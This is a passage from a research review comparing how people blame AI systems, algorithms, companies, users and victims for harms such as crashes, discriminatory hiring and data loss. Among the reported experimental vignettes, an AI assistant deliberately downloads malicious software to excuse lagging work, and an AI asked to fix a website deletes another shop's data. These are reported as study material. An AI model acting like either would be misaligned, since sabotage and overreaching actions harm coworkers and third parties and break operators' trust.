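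When only one driver, human or machine, made a mistake, that driver got far more blame than the other, and whether it was the human or the machine made no reliable difference. When both made mistakes, the human got more blame than the machine. The gap was about 17 points out of 100 in each of the first two studies, about 11 in a later study of 375 people, and less than 3 in the largest study, which had 2,000. The direction was consistent, but the usual effect is probably smaller than in the first two studies.

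Participants also blamed the machine less when the other driver was human. In the first study, a machine that failed as the main driver received a blame score of 68.0 when the standby driver was another machine and 57.2 when it was a human, although the machine had done the same thing in both cases. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, reported that participants thought the human and the machine equally competent, so low expectations of the machine do not explain the difference. Some participants rated the company that designed the car instead of the car itself, and the results count both as the "machine", so some of the leniency may have gone to the company.

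In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found in two studies that, overall, people blamed a machine more than a human for the same mistake when each was the car's only driver. The 198 people in the first study and 317 in the second read short stories about crashes. The situations were simple, complex or, in the second study, novel, such as having to cross a central line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle. The second study was inconclusive about simple situations.

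The difference in blame between machines and people was small, and the situation mattered far more. In the second study, average blame per story was about 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. Car developers and human drivers should therefore both expect much more blame for a crash in easy conditions than for one in a hard case.

Participants thought the machine more likely than the human to make a mistake, which suggests they did not blame it for falling short of a high opinion of it. Franklin and colleagues thought people might hold machines to a higher standard than humans even when they think machines drive worse, but their data could not confirm this.

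The findings of Awad and Franklin are compatible, because a machine driving alone has no partner who could have prevented the crash. Adding a human driver gives observers someone whose duty and ability to act they understand well. The Path Model therefore explains why the human gets a lot of blame. It explains why the machine then gets less only if people treat blame as a limited amount to share out, because the machine's own duty and ability have not changed.

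*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found some evidence that people divide blame between a human and a machine. Its three studies, with 628 participants in total, covered driving, medical and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted independently. In the first two studies, participants blamed whoever violated a norm more than whoever followed one, and the increase was the same for humans and machines. In the third, the more participants blamed one of the pair, the less they blamed the other, regardless of which was the machine.

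These even judgments differ from Awad's findings, perhaps because of supervision. In Awad's stories, a human always had some control over the car, either driving it or watching over the machine. Meier's machines acted on their own, so no human in charge could serve as an excuse. The three studies may also have missed a difference, because they averaged about 200 people each, too few to reliably detect a gap as small as the one Stojilović found with 2,647.

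### Blame, wrongness and emotion

Researchers also get different answers because they ask different questions. Hidalgo's main results concern how wrong people thought an action was, while Franklin's concern how much blame they thought the driver deserved. Answers to the two questions can differ even within one experiment. In a trolley study described in PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents*, participants rated a decision to act as equally wrong whether a human or an AI made it, but thought the AI deserved more blame.

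*Why human mistakes hurt more?* (Qin, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) reports, however, that people had stronger negative emotions about a human's errors than about an AI's. Its 2 × 2 experiment with 250 people varied whether a human or an AI made an error and whether the error was minor or severe, and the difference appeared at both levels of severity. It was greatest among people who saw AI as having much less experience than humans, and smaller among those who saw more experience in AI. Perceived agency made no significant difference.

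Zhang and colleagues found the reverse for judgments of wrongness, where agency mattered but experience did not. This may be because people judge how wrong an act was partly by what the agent was trying to do, while their feelings depend on whether the agent could have cared. A careless person could have been more considerate, and may not feel sorry. But Qin, Zhou and Zhong measured participants' existing views of AI rather than changing them, so people who attribute more experience to AI may differ in other ways that affect their emotions.

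If blame and emotion do separate in this way, they could affect a company differently. Someone who calmly blames an AI system may file a complaint but tell no one else. An angry person is more likely to post about the error or call a journalist, so the weaker emotion about AI errors would make such publicity less common.

The table lists the main comparisons and which of the two people judged more harshly.

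| Situation | What people rated | Judged more harshly | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident with physical injury | Wrongness | Machine | Hidalgo and colleagues |
| Discrimination | Wrongness | Human, slightly | Hidalgo and colleagues |
| One driver makes a mistake | Blame | Machine, slightly | Franklin and colleagues |
| One driver, few details known | Blame | Machine, slightly | Stojilović and colleagues |
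| One driver, full evidence | Blame | No difference found | Stojilović and colleagues |
| Two drivers, one makes a mistake | Blame and causal responsibility | No reliable difference | Awad and colleagues |
| Two drivers, both make mistakes | Blame and causal responsibility | Human | Awad and colleagues |
| Human and machine act independently | Blame | No difference found | Meier and colleagues |
| Minor or severe error | Negative emotion | Human | Qin, Zhou and Zhong |

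The evidence here shows no general leniency towards machines. A developer whose product acts alone and can injure people can expect, if anything, a harsher judgment than a person would get. Leniency is more likely when the product discriminates or when a human shares control of it. Both situations are common, since companies use AI to screen job applicants and often keep a person in the loop. People may also be lenient towards a machine but not towards its maker. In Stojilović's experiment, the company behind the self-driving car got about twice as much blame as the human driver's taxi company.

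### When one AI's misconduct counts against others

People may also hold one AI's behaviour against AI systems that had nothing to do with it. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) called this moral spillover and tested it in two experiments in *The AI Double Standard*, first released in 2024. Participants read about either a human or an AI assistant at work. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted coworkers' work. In the other, it installed ordinary software and did its job. Participants then rated how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to behave immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7.

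In the first experiment, with 720 participants, one chatbot's misconduct raised the rating for chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93, and one human's raised the rating for human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The two increases did not differ significantly. In the second experiment, with 684 participants, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated all AIs and all humans. The rating for AIs rose from 2.51 to 3.61, while the rating for humans barely changed, from 4.05 to 4.15.

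Manoli and colleagues called this a double standard and suggested that people see AIs as more similar to one another than humans are. People also know far more about humans than about AI, so they learn little new about humans in general from one human assistant's misconduct. Even after reading about the misconduct, participants rated AIs as less likely than humans to behave immorally, but a single case changed their opinion of AIs more easily.

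Deliberate sabotage is also an unusual kind of failure. Longoni and colleagues, whose research Manoli and colleagues summarise, studied errors closer to ordinary ones. In 13 experiments, mostly about government welfare programmes, with more than 3,000 people, an algorithm's mistake lowered people's opinion of other algorithms more than a person's mistake lowered their opinion of other people.

Spillover's effect on a developer's incentives depends on whether it adds to the blame for the developer's own product or replaces some of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an error costs the AI industry $10 million in lost business. The developer at fault loses $4 million because customers distrust its product. All AI companies, including that developer, share the other $6 million in proportion to their market share, because some customers now distrust all AI products. A developer at fault with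 30% of the market would lose $5.8 million, which is the $4 million plus $1.8 million of the shared loss. It would not spend $7 million on a safeguard to prevent the error, even though doing so would save the industry $3 million overall. A developer with 5% of the market would lose only $4.3 million and have even less reason to pay for the safeguard.

If spillover adds the $6 million loss, the developer still has more reason to be careful than if it stood to lose only $4 million. But if those customers would otherwise have blamed this developer alone, spillover protects it from much of the cost. Manoli's second experiment weakly suggests that the loss is additional. The misbehaving AI's rating worsened by about 2.8 points, compared with 1.1 for AIs in general, so participants did not simply blame AI as a whole. However, they were not asked about any company, and real customers may not know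 which developer's model is inside the product that failed.

Spillover also reduces the reward for being careful. A developer that spends heavily on safety can still lose customers because of a rival's failure, and it will struggle to charge more for a safer product if buyers think all AI systems are alike. It may also hesitate to publicise the rival's failure, since doing so could hurt its own sales. But it has a reason to support safety standards that bind its rivals too.

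## Whether people are easier on a company when its algorithm did the harm

Leniency towards machines does little to protect companies if people still blame the company that chose to use the machine. The best-known evidence that such leniency does protect companies comes from pre-2025 research on hiring discrimination.

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2022) reports eight studies by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, who call this difference the "algorithmic outrage deficit". They modelled their scenarios on a tool Amazon had built to screen job applicants, which marked down résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Amazon scrapped the tool and said it had never used it.

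### Outrage at a hiring algorithm

In the main test, 770 Americans read about AeonTech, a fictional software company that received many applications from women but hired almost none. An audit traced the problem to the first stage of hiring, where either a human resources specialist or a self-learning algorithm rated each application from one to five stars and systematically gave women fewer. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much the discrimination angered, outraged and disgusted them. The average rating was lower for the algorithm (61.1) than for the specialist (73.4; d = 0.42), but still well above the midpoint of the scale.

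Five replications, covering discrimination by race, age and gender, all found a deficit, with effect sizes from 0.26 to 0.80. The largest effect came from the smallest sample, of 122 people, and the smallest effect came from a sample of 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population. Small samples give erratic estimates, so the deficit among the general public is probably nearer the bottom of that range.

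In two of the eight studies, Bigman and colleagues recruited more participants after an inconclusive first result, which makes a false positive more likely. In the main test, the first 240 people showed a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in ten, so the researchers increased the sample to about 800. They also added people to a later study after the first 480 proved too few. They disclosed both decisions and registered the additions beforehand, and the final gap in the main test is too large for the added recruitment to explain.

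### Why an algorithm seems less prejudiced

Bigman and colleagues argued that people get angry about discrimination partly because of the motive they see behind it, and that they see less prejudice in an algorithm than in a person. In their first study, participants rated how far the specialist or the algorithm was sexist, disliked women and did not want to hire them. The specialist averaged 72.4 out of 100 and the algorithm 54.0, so many people were willing to call a program sexist. They also rated the algorithm as much more objective than the specialist (51.0 against 25.5), although both had treated women the same way.

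The main test shows how this could produce the deficit. Participants rated the algorithm 15.3 points lower on prejudice than the specialist. Among people who read the same version, each extra point of perceived prejudice went with about 0.85 extra points of outrage:

15.3 × 0.85 ≈ 13.0

The actual gap in outrage was 12.3 points, so differences in perceived prejudice could account for all of it. But this calculation relies on a correlation, and people may have rated the culprit as more prejudiced because they were already outraged.

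The researchers tested the cause more directly by changing what people knew about the programmers. In this study, 783 people in the United States and Canada imagined that the discrimination had happened at Amazon. On a scale from 1 to 7, their outrage averaged 5.85 when a human was responsible and 5.52 when an algorithm of unstated origin was responsible (d = 0.28).

Other participants learned that an outside firm had built the algorithm. When the firm had male leaders, 95% male programmers and lower pay for women, outrage rose to 5.83, almost exactly the level for a human. When it had female leaders and equal pay for men and women, outrage at the same harm fell to 4.96. Bigman and colleagues acknowledged that participants may have disliked the sexist firm without seeing more prejudice in its algorithm. Either way, journalists who investigate how a company built its system could restore much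 of the outrage that companies escape when an algorithm does the harm.

Another study fits the theory less well. All 737 participants read about an algorithm, but half read that it was humanlike, with its own tastes, opinions and social preferences. This raised perceived prejudice from 46.4 to 59.8, which should have raised outrage by about nine points if prejudice were all that mattered. Outrage barely changed (52.1 and 51.8). Bigman and colleagues suggested that a humanlike machine also inspires trust and forgiveness, and that this cancelled out the extra anger. That is possible, but the study did not measure trust or forgiveness.

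People's weaker outrage at harm done by algorithms does not seem to come from ignorance about AI. Among 155 technology workers at five Norwegian companies, outrage averaged 6.16 out of 7 when an algorithm did the harm and 6.60 when a human did (d = 0.34). The gap was widest among those who said they knew most about AI and absent among those who said they knew least. Teaching people about AI might therefore widen the gap, although these workers rated their own knowledge and were not tested on it.

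### Outrage at the company

In the results described so far, participants mostly rated their outrage at the discrimination itself. In three of the studies, participants answered questions about the company, and the results are mixed.

In the first of these, 458 people rated their outrage at AeonTech twice, once after reading only that it used an algorithm or a specialist to screen applicants, and again after learning about the discrimination. In the second, 211 people compared two companies, one that used an algorithm and one that used a specialist. Some of them read that both companies discriminated against women, and rated how much blame, punishment and anger each deserved. In the third, 225 men judged a lawsuit against AeonTech.

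| What participants rated, from 0 to 100 | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage at the company before news of discrimination | 23.6 | 11.4 |
| Outrage at the company after the news | 64.5 | 60.2 |
| Negative view of the company | 54.4 | 59.7 |
| Company's liability for intentional discrimination | 49.1 | 66.6 |

People were annoyed by the use of an algorithm to screen applicants even before they heard about discrimination. That news raised outrage by about 41 points for the company with the algorithm and 49 for the company with the specialist. Bigman and colleagues emphasised the smaller rise for the algorithm, but a company has to deal with all of the public's anger, including any that came before the news. The final ratings did not differ significantly, and if anything the company with the algorithm faced slightly more outrage. The design may have hidden a tendency to be less outraged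 when an algorithm discriminates, since people who had already said they disliked the algorithm may have wanted their second answer to be consistent with the first.

The side-by-side comparison found a deficit of only about five points. It also made the contrast between human and algorithm easy to notice, and a real customer rarely sees that contrast. The other participants read that both companies had unusually good records on hiring women, and they gave less credit to the one that used an algorithm (41.9 against 50.8). A company may therefore lose less when its algorithm is unfair, but also gain less when it is fair.

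The lawsuit produced the largest gap (d = 0.61), but it alleged intentional discrimination, which limits what the gap shows about accountability. Participants read that the women had to show intentional prejudice, and one of the statements participants rated was "I would support a verdict that said the company had discriminatory intent". Someone who sees less prejudice in an algorithm should find less liability under that standard. US law also allows disparate-impact claims, which challenge a practice for its unjustified unequal effects and need no proof of intent. The study did not test such claims, so it does not show that people would generally excuse a company from paying for a discriminatory algorithm.

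The Norwegian workers answered questions that dealt more directly with remedies. They rated how far their company should apologise publicly, carry out an internal audit and try to hire more women, and whether it should get rid of the algorithm or the person, depending on the version they read. Their answers did not differ significantly between the two versions, although they were less outraged by the algorithm. With only 155 people, the study could easily have missed a small difference, but it is a reason not to assume that less outrage means weaker demands for a remedy.

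### When a brand's algorithm fails

Motive matters unusually heavily in how people judge discrimination. Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, studied a wider range of errors and asked what people thought of the brand afterwards. In one experiment, 403 people read about an investment company. Those told it had lost customers' money rated it 4.55 out of 7 when an algorithm had made the error and 3.63 when a financial manager had (d ≈ 0.55). When nothing had gone wrong, ratings did not differ significantly between a company that relied on algorithms and one that relied on employees. In another experiment, on a recall of 4.8 million Fiat Chrysler vehicles, the gap was smaller (4.59 against 4.17, d ≈ 0.25).

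In one experiment, participants experienced the error themselves. After 177 students typed out a newspaper article, the laboratory administrator told them that a glitch had lost their work. Of those told that an algorithm error had caused the glitch, 64% agreed to do the task again, compared with 42% of those told that a human error had caused it. This is better evidence than a rating because it measures what annoyed people were willing to do. But the students had lost only a little time, and they received course credit either way.

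Srinivasan and Abi explained the leniency by mind perception, arguing that people see less agency in an algorithm, so they hold it less responsible and judge the brand less harshly. If so, anything that makes an algorithm seem more like a person should reduce the leniency. They tested four such features and then two ways of responding to an error. The table gives the average opinion of the brand, where 7 is the most favourable.

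| Error and circumstances | Algorithm | Human | Advantage of algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments, plain algorithm | 4.25 | 3.63 | +0.62 |
| Investments, algorithm called Charles | 3.74 | 3.63 | +0.11 |
| Offensive tweets, plain algorithm | 4.76 | 4.20 | +0.56 |
| Offensive tweets, machine learning | 4.21 | 4.20 | +0.01 |
| University admissions, test scores | 4.46 | 3.99 | +0.47 |
| University admissions, personality | 3.76 | 4.28 | −0.52 |
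| Fashion advice, no interaction | 3.82 | 3.37 | +0.45 |
| Fashion advice, interaction | 3.41 | 3.48 | −0.07 |
| Car recall, more technological supervision | 4.71 | 4.15 | +0.56 |
| Car recall, more human supervision | 4.13 | 4.63 | −0.50 |

The leniency people showed a company when its algorithm did the harm mostly or entirely disappeared if the algorithm had a human name, could learn or talked with the customer. For a subjective task, the effect reversed, and people thought worse of a university when an algorithm, rather than staff, had wrongly marked down Asian American applicants on traits such as likability and courage.

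These results partly conflict with Bigman's. AeonTech's algorithm was self-learning and had a name, though not a human one, and it judged how well applicants fitted a job, which is at least partly subjective. It still caused less outrage than a specialist did. However, the two teams measured different things, and someone may be less outraged by a discriminatory act without liking the brand any better.

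The last two rows matter most for correcting errors. In one experiment, 368 participants read that, after the recall, Fiat Chrysler would increase either managerial or technological supervision of its manufacturing. When an algorithm had made the error, they preferred the company that promised technological supervision. Srinivasan and Abi therefore advised marketers not to publicise human supervision after an algorithm error, while noting that it "may actually be effective in fixing the algorithm". A company could follow this advice and still add human supervisors without publicising them, but one that cared mainly about its image might choose technological supervision even if human supervision would work better. The evidence is a single experiment with modest effects, and its participants had no way to tell which kind of supervision would prevent another fault.

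Srinivasan and Abi considered only one error at a time and excluded disasters with dozens of deaths, where they expected extremely negative reactions whether a human or an algorithm was responsible. They also did not ask participants to distinguish the brand from the algorithm's designers. Some participants may have had the designers in mind anyway. In the investment experiment with Charles, those who read about the plain algorithm still rated how far the source of the error was human at an average of 4.15 out of 7.

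### When the algorithm gives a discriminatory reason

In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) asked 1,153 participants across three studies how much blame an AI, its developer and its deployer each deserved. In the first study, a technology firm's AI rejected a job applicant called Taylor. The AI either gave no reason, cited Taylor's lack of experience, or cited the fact that she was a woman.

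The sexist reason made people blame the developer and the firm more, but not the AI. The reason participants read explained about 17% of the variation in blame for the developer, 8% for the firm and a negligible amount for the AI. The pattern was similar when a hospital's AI gave low priority to a patient with symptoms of a heart attack. A discriminatory reason mainly increased blame for the developer, while the patient's death mainly increased blame for the hospital. Doctors may lawfully consider race in some decisions about kidney disease, so in the third study Lima and colleagues added a version in which the AI gave race as its reason for giving low priority to a patient with kidney failure, and participants again blamed the developer more.

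Participants who said the AI was at fault blamed its developer slightly more than other participants did, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Participants also thought that developers and deployers had a greater duty than the AI to make sure its decisions were correct.

Lima and colleagues had no version in which a human discriminated, so they could not test for an outrage deficit. Their results do suggest that plain unfairness might limit one, because people then focus on the company that built the system rather than on the system itself. But discrimination by real hiring algorithms is rarely so plain. Lima and colleagues noted that most of the algorithms found to discriminate did so indirectly, without openly using gender as a factor.

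An ordinary explanation, such as lack of experience, did not change how much people blamed anyone. A developer therefore gains little protection from a system that explains itself, and risks considerable blame if the explanation reveals something unfair. So the developer has a reason to keep such explanations from the public, even though they would help people find the fault.

### People from the group that was harmed

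Most of Bigman's participants were bystanders to the discrimination, and the people it affects may be less lenient. In the British replication, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a human did. Among women, the reduction was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance. The difference between the men's and women's reductions was significant, but the researchers had not planned that comparison and called for more research. This difference is also a reason for caution about the lawsuit study, because all its participants were men.

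Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026), in *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, studied members of groups that US law protects from discrimination. In one experiment, 191 women rated a company 2.53 out of 7 if its recruiting algorithm discriminated against women and 3.55 if it favoured them. Three further experiments varied the reason for the bias. They found that members of the affected group do not react to all algorithmic discrimination in the same way:

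- African Americans were less willing to recommend a hospital chain whose facial recognition failed African American doctors if unrepresentative training data had caused the failure (3.24) than if they did not read about that cause (4.04).
- African Americans thought worse of a car insurer that overcharged Black customers if its algorithm had relied on a proxy, meaning a characteristic that stands in for race (1.81, against 2.34 without that explanation).
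- Women thought better of a university whose algorithm discriminated against female students if it had relied on factual historical statistics about women (4.66, against 4.11 without that explanation).

Sarial-Abi and Giannetti argued that people react badly when an algorithm seems to sort others into social groups as a prejudiced human would, and that statistics seem more objective. The women who read the statistical explanation rated the discriminating university above the midpoint of the scale and no lower than a university whose algorithm had favoured women (4.23). Sarial-Abi and Giannetti worried that this muted response could make discrimination seem legitimate.

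It could also affect which explanation a company publishes. An algorithm can discriminate for several reasons at once. A lender's program might use postcodes as a proxy for race, learn from unrepresentative records and reflect real statistics about past borrowers. If the lender mentions only the statistics, it may face less anger from the people it harmed. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti suggested that companies could reduce negative reactions by making clear that their algorithms do not categorise people the way humans do, although they said that companies remain accountable for the discrimination.

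These experiments compared discrimination by an algorithm with favouritism by an algorithm, not with discrimination by a human. They show that people from affected groups can be very critical of companies, but not whether they would be more critical if a human had been responsible. *For Me or Against Me?* comes closer, finding that people who received an unfavourable decision thought it fairer, and reacted less negatively, when it came from an AI rather than a human. However, they did not necessarily attribute the decision to discrimination. A rejected applicant who assumes the program was fair has little reason to complain or to ask for evidence that might show that it wasn't.

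Sarial-Abi and Giannetti also looked at real complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator. They found 2,244 complaints from older Americans that mentioned terms such as "algorithm" or "computer", and classed the 264 that contained words related to bias, fairness or justice as alleging discrimination. Those 264 were more negative in tone. But words such as "unfair" and "prejudice" are negative in themselves, so the method may have produced part of this result. The search would also have picked up any complaint that merely cited the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The database includes only people who complained, so it can't show how older customers who let an error pass felt about it.

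### Public bodies, service robots and chatbots

*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (2025) found that people held public organisations no less responsible when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did. This conflicts with Bigman's lawsuit study, but not with the study in which outrage at the company ended up about equal. People may expect more of a public body than of a business because they often cannot go elsewhere.

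The same research did find that people held a public organisation less responsible for a discriminatory algorithm when it had obtained the algorithm from outside than when it had developed it in-house. A city that buys a flawed benefits system might therefore face less criticism than one that builds its own. The developer could then receive more blame, or it could just face less pressure from the city to fix the system.

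According to *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of research on trust, people who read about a mistake that cost customers money held a service robot less responsible than a human employee, but thought the company should bear more responsibility when the robot made the mistake. The review suggests that people see a robot as having less control over its task, which the company decided to give it.

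Chatbots and AI agents differ from the algorithms in Bigman's and Srinivasan's scenarios, most of which scored applicants, picked content or controlled a car. Many chatbots have a name, learn from data, converse with customers and give advice on subjective matters. Those four features removed or reversed the advantage brands had when an algorithm made the error. If those results carry over, a company should expect little leniency when its chatbot misleads a customer as Air Canada's misled Moffatt. But Srinivasan and Abi tested the features one at a time in 2021 or earlier, when "machine learning" may have struck people as more remarkable than it does now. A humanlike algorithm in Bigman's scenarios also caused no more outrage than a machinelike one, which is another reason to doubt that making a system seem human always reduces goodwill toward the company.

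## How blame is divided among the AI, the company, the user and the victim

When people blame an AI system for an error, they may shift some of the blame from the company to the AI, or they may blame the company as much as they otherwise would. Researchers have found both patterns, partly because they measure blame in two ways. Some have participants divide 100% of the responsibility among several parties, so assigning more to one leaves less for the others. Others have participants rate each party separately, so every rating can be high.

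In an invented example, people rate a company's blame for an error at 8 out of 10 and its chatbot's at 2, so the company has 80% of the total blame. If the company gives the chatbot a human name and people raise the chatbot's rating to 8, the company's share drops to 50%, even though people still rate the company's blame at 8.

### When an AI seems to have a mind

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, used both kinds of question. In the first of three studies, 180 people read stories based on real incidents, such as a photo app that labelled a man's African American friends "gorillas". They divided responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. On average, they assigned 8% to the AI, 40% to the programmer and 35% to the company. People who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share. Each extra point of perceived mind, on a seven-point scale,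 was associated with about 3.8 more percentage points for the AI and 3.0 fewer for the company.

The other two studies were experiments in which some participants read about an ordinary AI and others read about one with human traits. In the second study, 163 people read about an AI that put high-status people first in line for vaccines, one that censored important news, or both. The humanlike version was described as a man with a height, an age and hobbies. In the third, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. The humanlike version was named Tony, could make intentional decisions and liked to play the guitar.

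| Party | Separate rating (1 to 7), ordinary AI | Separate rating, humanlike AI | Share of 100%, ordinary AI | Share of 100%, humanlike AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| Company's AI team | not rated | not rated | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 11.2% | 11.1% |

People blamed the AI more when it had human traits, by both measures. In the third study, these traits reduced the company's share of the blame, but in the second, the company's separate blame rating was slightly higher for the humanlike AI, though not significantly. The two studies used different stories, so the type of question may not be the only reason their results for the company differed.

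The fall in the company's share is also weak evidence. It is barely significant (p = 0.045), and only on a one-tailed test, which checks for a change in one direction. It would not have met the usual 0.05 threshold on a test that allowed for either a rise or a fall. Joo also listed the company, its AI team and the programmer as separate parties. A company is generally responsible for the people who work for it, and if it was responsible for both the team and the programmer, its combined share fell only from 83.0% to 78.7%.

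The right measure depends on what people do with their blame. When a jury divides fault by percentage, blame on another party can save a company money. A customer deciding whether to complain can be furious with both the chatbot and the airline, without dividing the blame between them.

Ordinary wording, such as saying that a model "thinks", can make AI seem human. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such wording affects whom people hold responsible for harm. In the main experiment, 718 people in the United States read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Half the versions used humanlike wording and half avoided it. Before and after reading, participants considered short stories of AI-related harm, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and ranked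 the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI from most to least responsible.

Across the two technologies, humanlike wording made no substantial difference to the rankings. For language models alone, there was evidence of little or no effect on the developer's rank, but the results for the user and the AI were inconclusive. After reading articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI, a further 97 people had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, but their rankings of users and developers changed little or not at all. People's ideas about who is responsible may be harder to shift than their opinion of AI.

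However, a ranking is a coarse measure, because people could blame a developer much less than before and still rank it first. Hou and colleagues also tested the effect of only a single reading session, and years of reading about models that "think" and "decide" could have a larger effect.

### Where the AI's share of the fault goes

An American court cannot make an AI system pay, because the system is not a legal person. Jurors who think an AI is partly at fault must assign that fault to someone else or drop it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied where that fault goes. They called its movement to anyone other than the company behind the AI "blame leakage".

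The study's 199 participants, all university graduates living in the United States, acted as mock jurors. Each judged two of four fictional lawsuits over a $100,000 loss. In one, an editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system to get feedback. The system memorised the file and reproduced long excerpts for other users, and the author lost a book deal. In another, a restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix a slow website, and it deleted data belonging to a neighbour's shop on the same server. The other two cases involved a fake kidnapping call and a diet plan that put someone in hospital.

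Participants first learned a simplified legal test of fault. An act counted only if it showed a lack of reasonable care, if the harm would probably not have happened without it, and if the harm was foreseeable. The experiment then had three phases:

1. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI.
2. They learned that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and divided 100% among the other three.
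3. They learned legal rules that turn shares of fault into money, and divided the fault again while a calculator showed what each party would pay or receive.

Of the 190 participants who passed the reading checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. Participants disagreed about what the AI's fault meant for the company. One gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the shop's data and put no separate blame on its maker, since the maker "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35% but wrote that the AI could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

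Nguyen and colleagues measured leakage in two ways. The absolute measure assumes that the deployer should take over the AI's whole share, so any increase for the victim or the user counts as leakage:

absolute leakage = (victim's share in phase 2 − victim's share in phase 1) + (user's share in phase 2 − user's share in phase 1)

The proportional measure assumes that participants simply scale up the three remaining shares until they total 100. If a is the AI's share in phase 1, then:

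expected share = 100 × share in phase 1 / (100 − a)

proportional leakage = (victim's share in phase 2 − victim's expected share) + (user's share in phase 2 − user's expected share)

Three participants who judged the leaked novel show how the measures differ. All three first gave the victim 10%, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. The table shows their answers in phase 2 and how each would affect the author's $100,000 claim if the law reduces compensation by the victim's share and each defendant pays only for its own fault.

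| Victim, deployer, user in phase 2 | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage | Most the victim can recover | Deployer's part of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 55, 35 | 0 | −7.9 | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| 12, 47, 41 | 8 | about 0 | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| 25, 30, 45 | 25 | 17.1 | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The first participant moved the AI's entire share to the deployer. The second spread it proportionally among the other parties, which counts as leakage only by the absolute measure. The third gave the deployer less fault than before, even though the AI's 15% was available to reassign. The third answer would cost the author 15,000 dollars and save the deployer 25,000 compared with the first. If the user had no money, the author would collect 30,000 dollars under the third answer and 55,000 under the first. In a state that denies compensation to anyone even slightly at fault, the author would get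 nothing under any of the three answers.

Participants had blamed the AI in 97 of the judgments that passed the checks. By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 (73%): to the user alone in 31, the victim alone in 23 and both in 17. By the proportional measure, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). The proportional measure excludes two judgments in which the AI had received all the fault, because no one else had a share to scale up.

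The choice between these measures depends on what an AI system most resembles in law. If it resembles an employee, the company should take on all of the AI's share of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania case in which a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court held the employer responsible for the combined 64%. If the AI is more like a bankrupt defendant, the other parties would split its share in proportion to their own fault, which is how American courts usually treat a share that a defendant can't pay.

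Some of the leakage was reasonable. In the kidnapping and diet cases, the researchers had deliberately given the company no part in causing the harm, so participants who moved the AI's fault to the victim or the user were following the story. The published percentages imply that 25 of the 97 judgments came from those two cases. Even if blame leaked in all 25, it must also have leaked in at least 46 of the other 72, where the company's product had contributed to the harm. The absolute finding therefore does not depend on the two cases, but the proportional finding may, because they could account for nearly all of the 26.

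But the proportional measure can also miss a large shift. Suppose a juror gives the victim 20% of the fault, the user 15%, the AI 65% and the deployer nothing. Removing the AI and scaling the other shares up to 100% gives the victim about 57%, the user about 43% and the deployer still nothing. All of the AI's fault has moved to the victim and the user, yet proportional leakage is zero.

Nguyen and colleagues did not test why blame moved to victims. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) summarises two general explanations that psychologists have proposed for victim-blaming. People who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was, and many want to believe the world is just and controllable. The victims in Nguyen's stories had also made real mistakes. The shop owner, for example, had ignored two emails recommending backups. Much less blame might shift from the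 AI to a victim who had not been careless.

In Nguyen's study, participants who thought the AI systems in their own lives could plan or feel assigned only slightly more fault to the AI in the stories, and the difference could have been chance. This does not necessarily contradict Joo's result, because Joo varied how the AI in the story appeared, while Nguyen's participants rated the AI they used every day.

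The third phase tested whether jurors would change their view of the facts to get a particular payout. Some of the rules have a sharp threshold, such as one under which a victim who is 49% at fault can recover 51% of the loss but a victim who is 50% at fault gets nothing. After learning such a rule, participants moved across the threshold in only 10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 among those who had learned only rules without a threshold. The few who crossed did not mention the money. One lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and repeated the same reasons almost word for word.

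Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose that when both a deployer and a user have been careless with generative AI, the victim should be able to collect the full compensation from either. In the third participant's version of the novel case, the author could then recover 75,000 dollars from the deployer even if the user had no money. The author would still lose the remaining 25,000 dollars, because the rule does not cover the share of blame that has shifted to the victim.

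The study treats the company that developed the AI system and the company that deployed it as one corporation. Nguyen and colleagues argue that two such companies can settle their shares of responsibility by contract, but the experiment cannot show which of them people would blame when they are separate.

### When people know what the developer did

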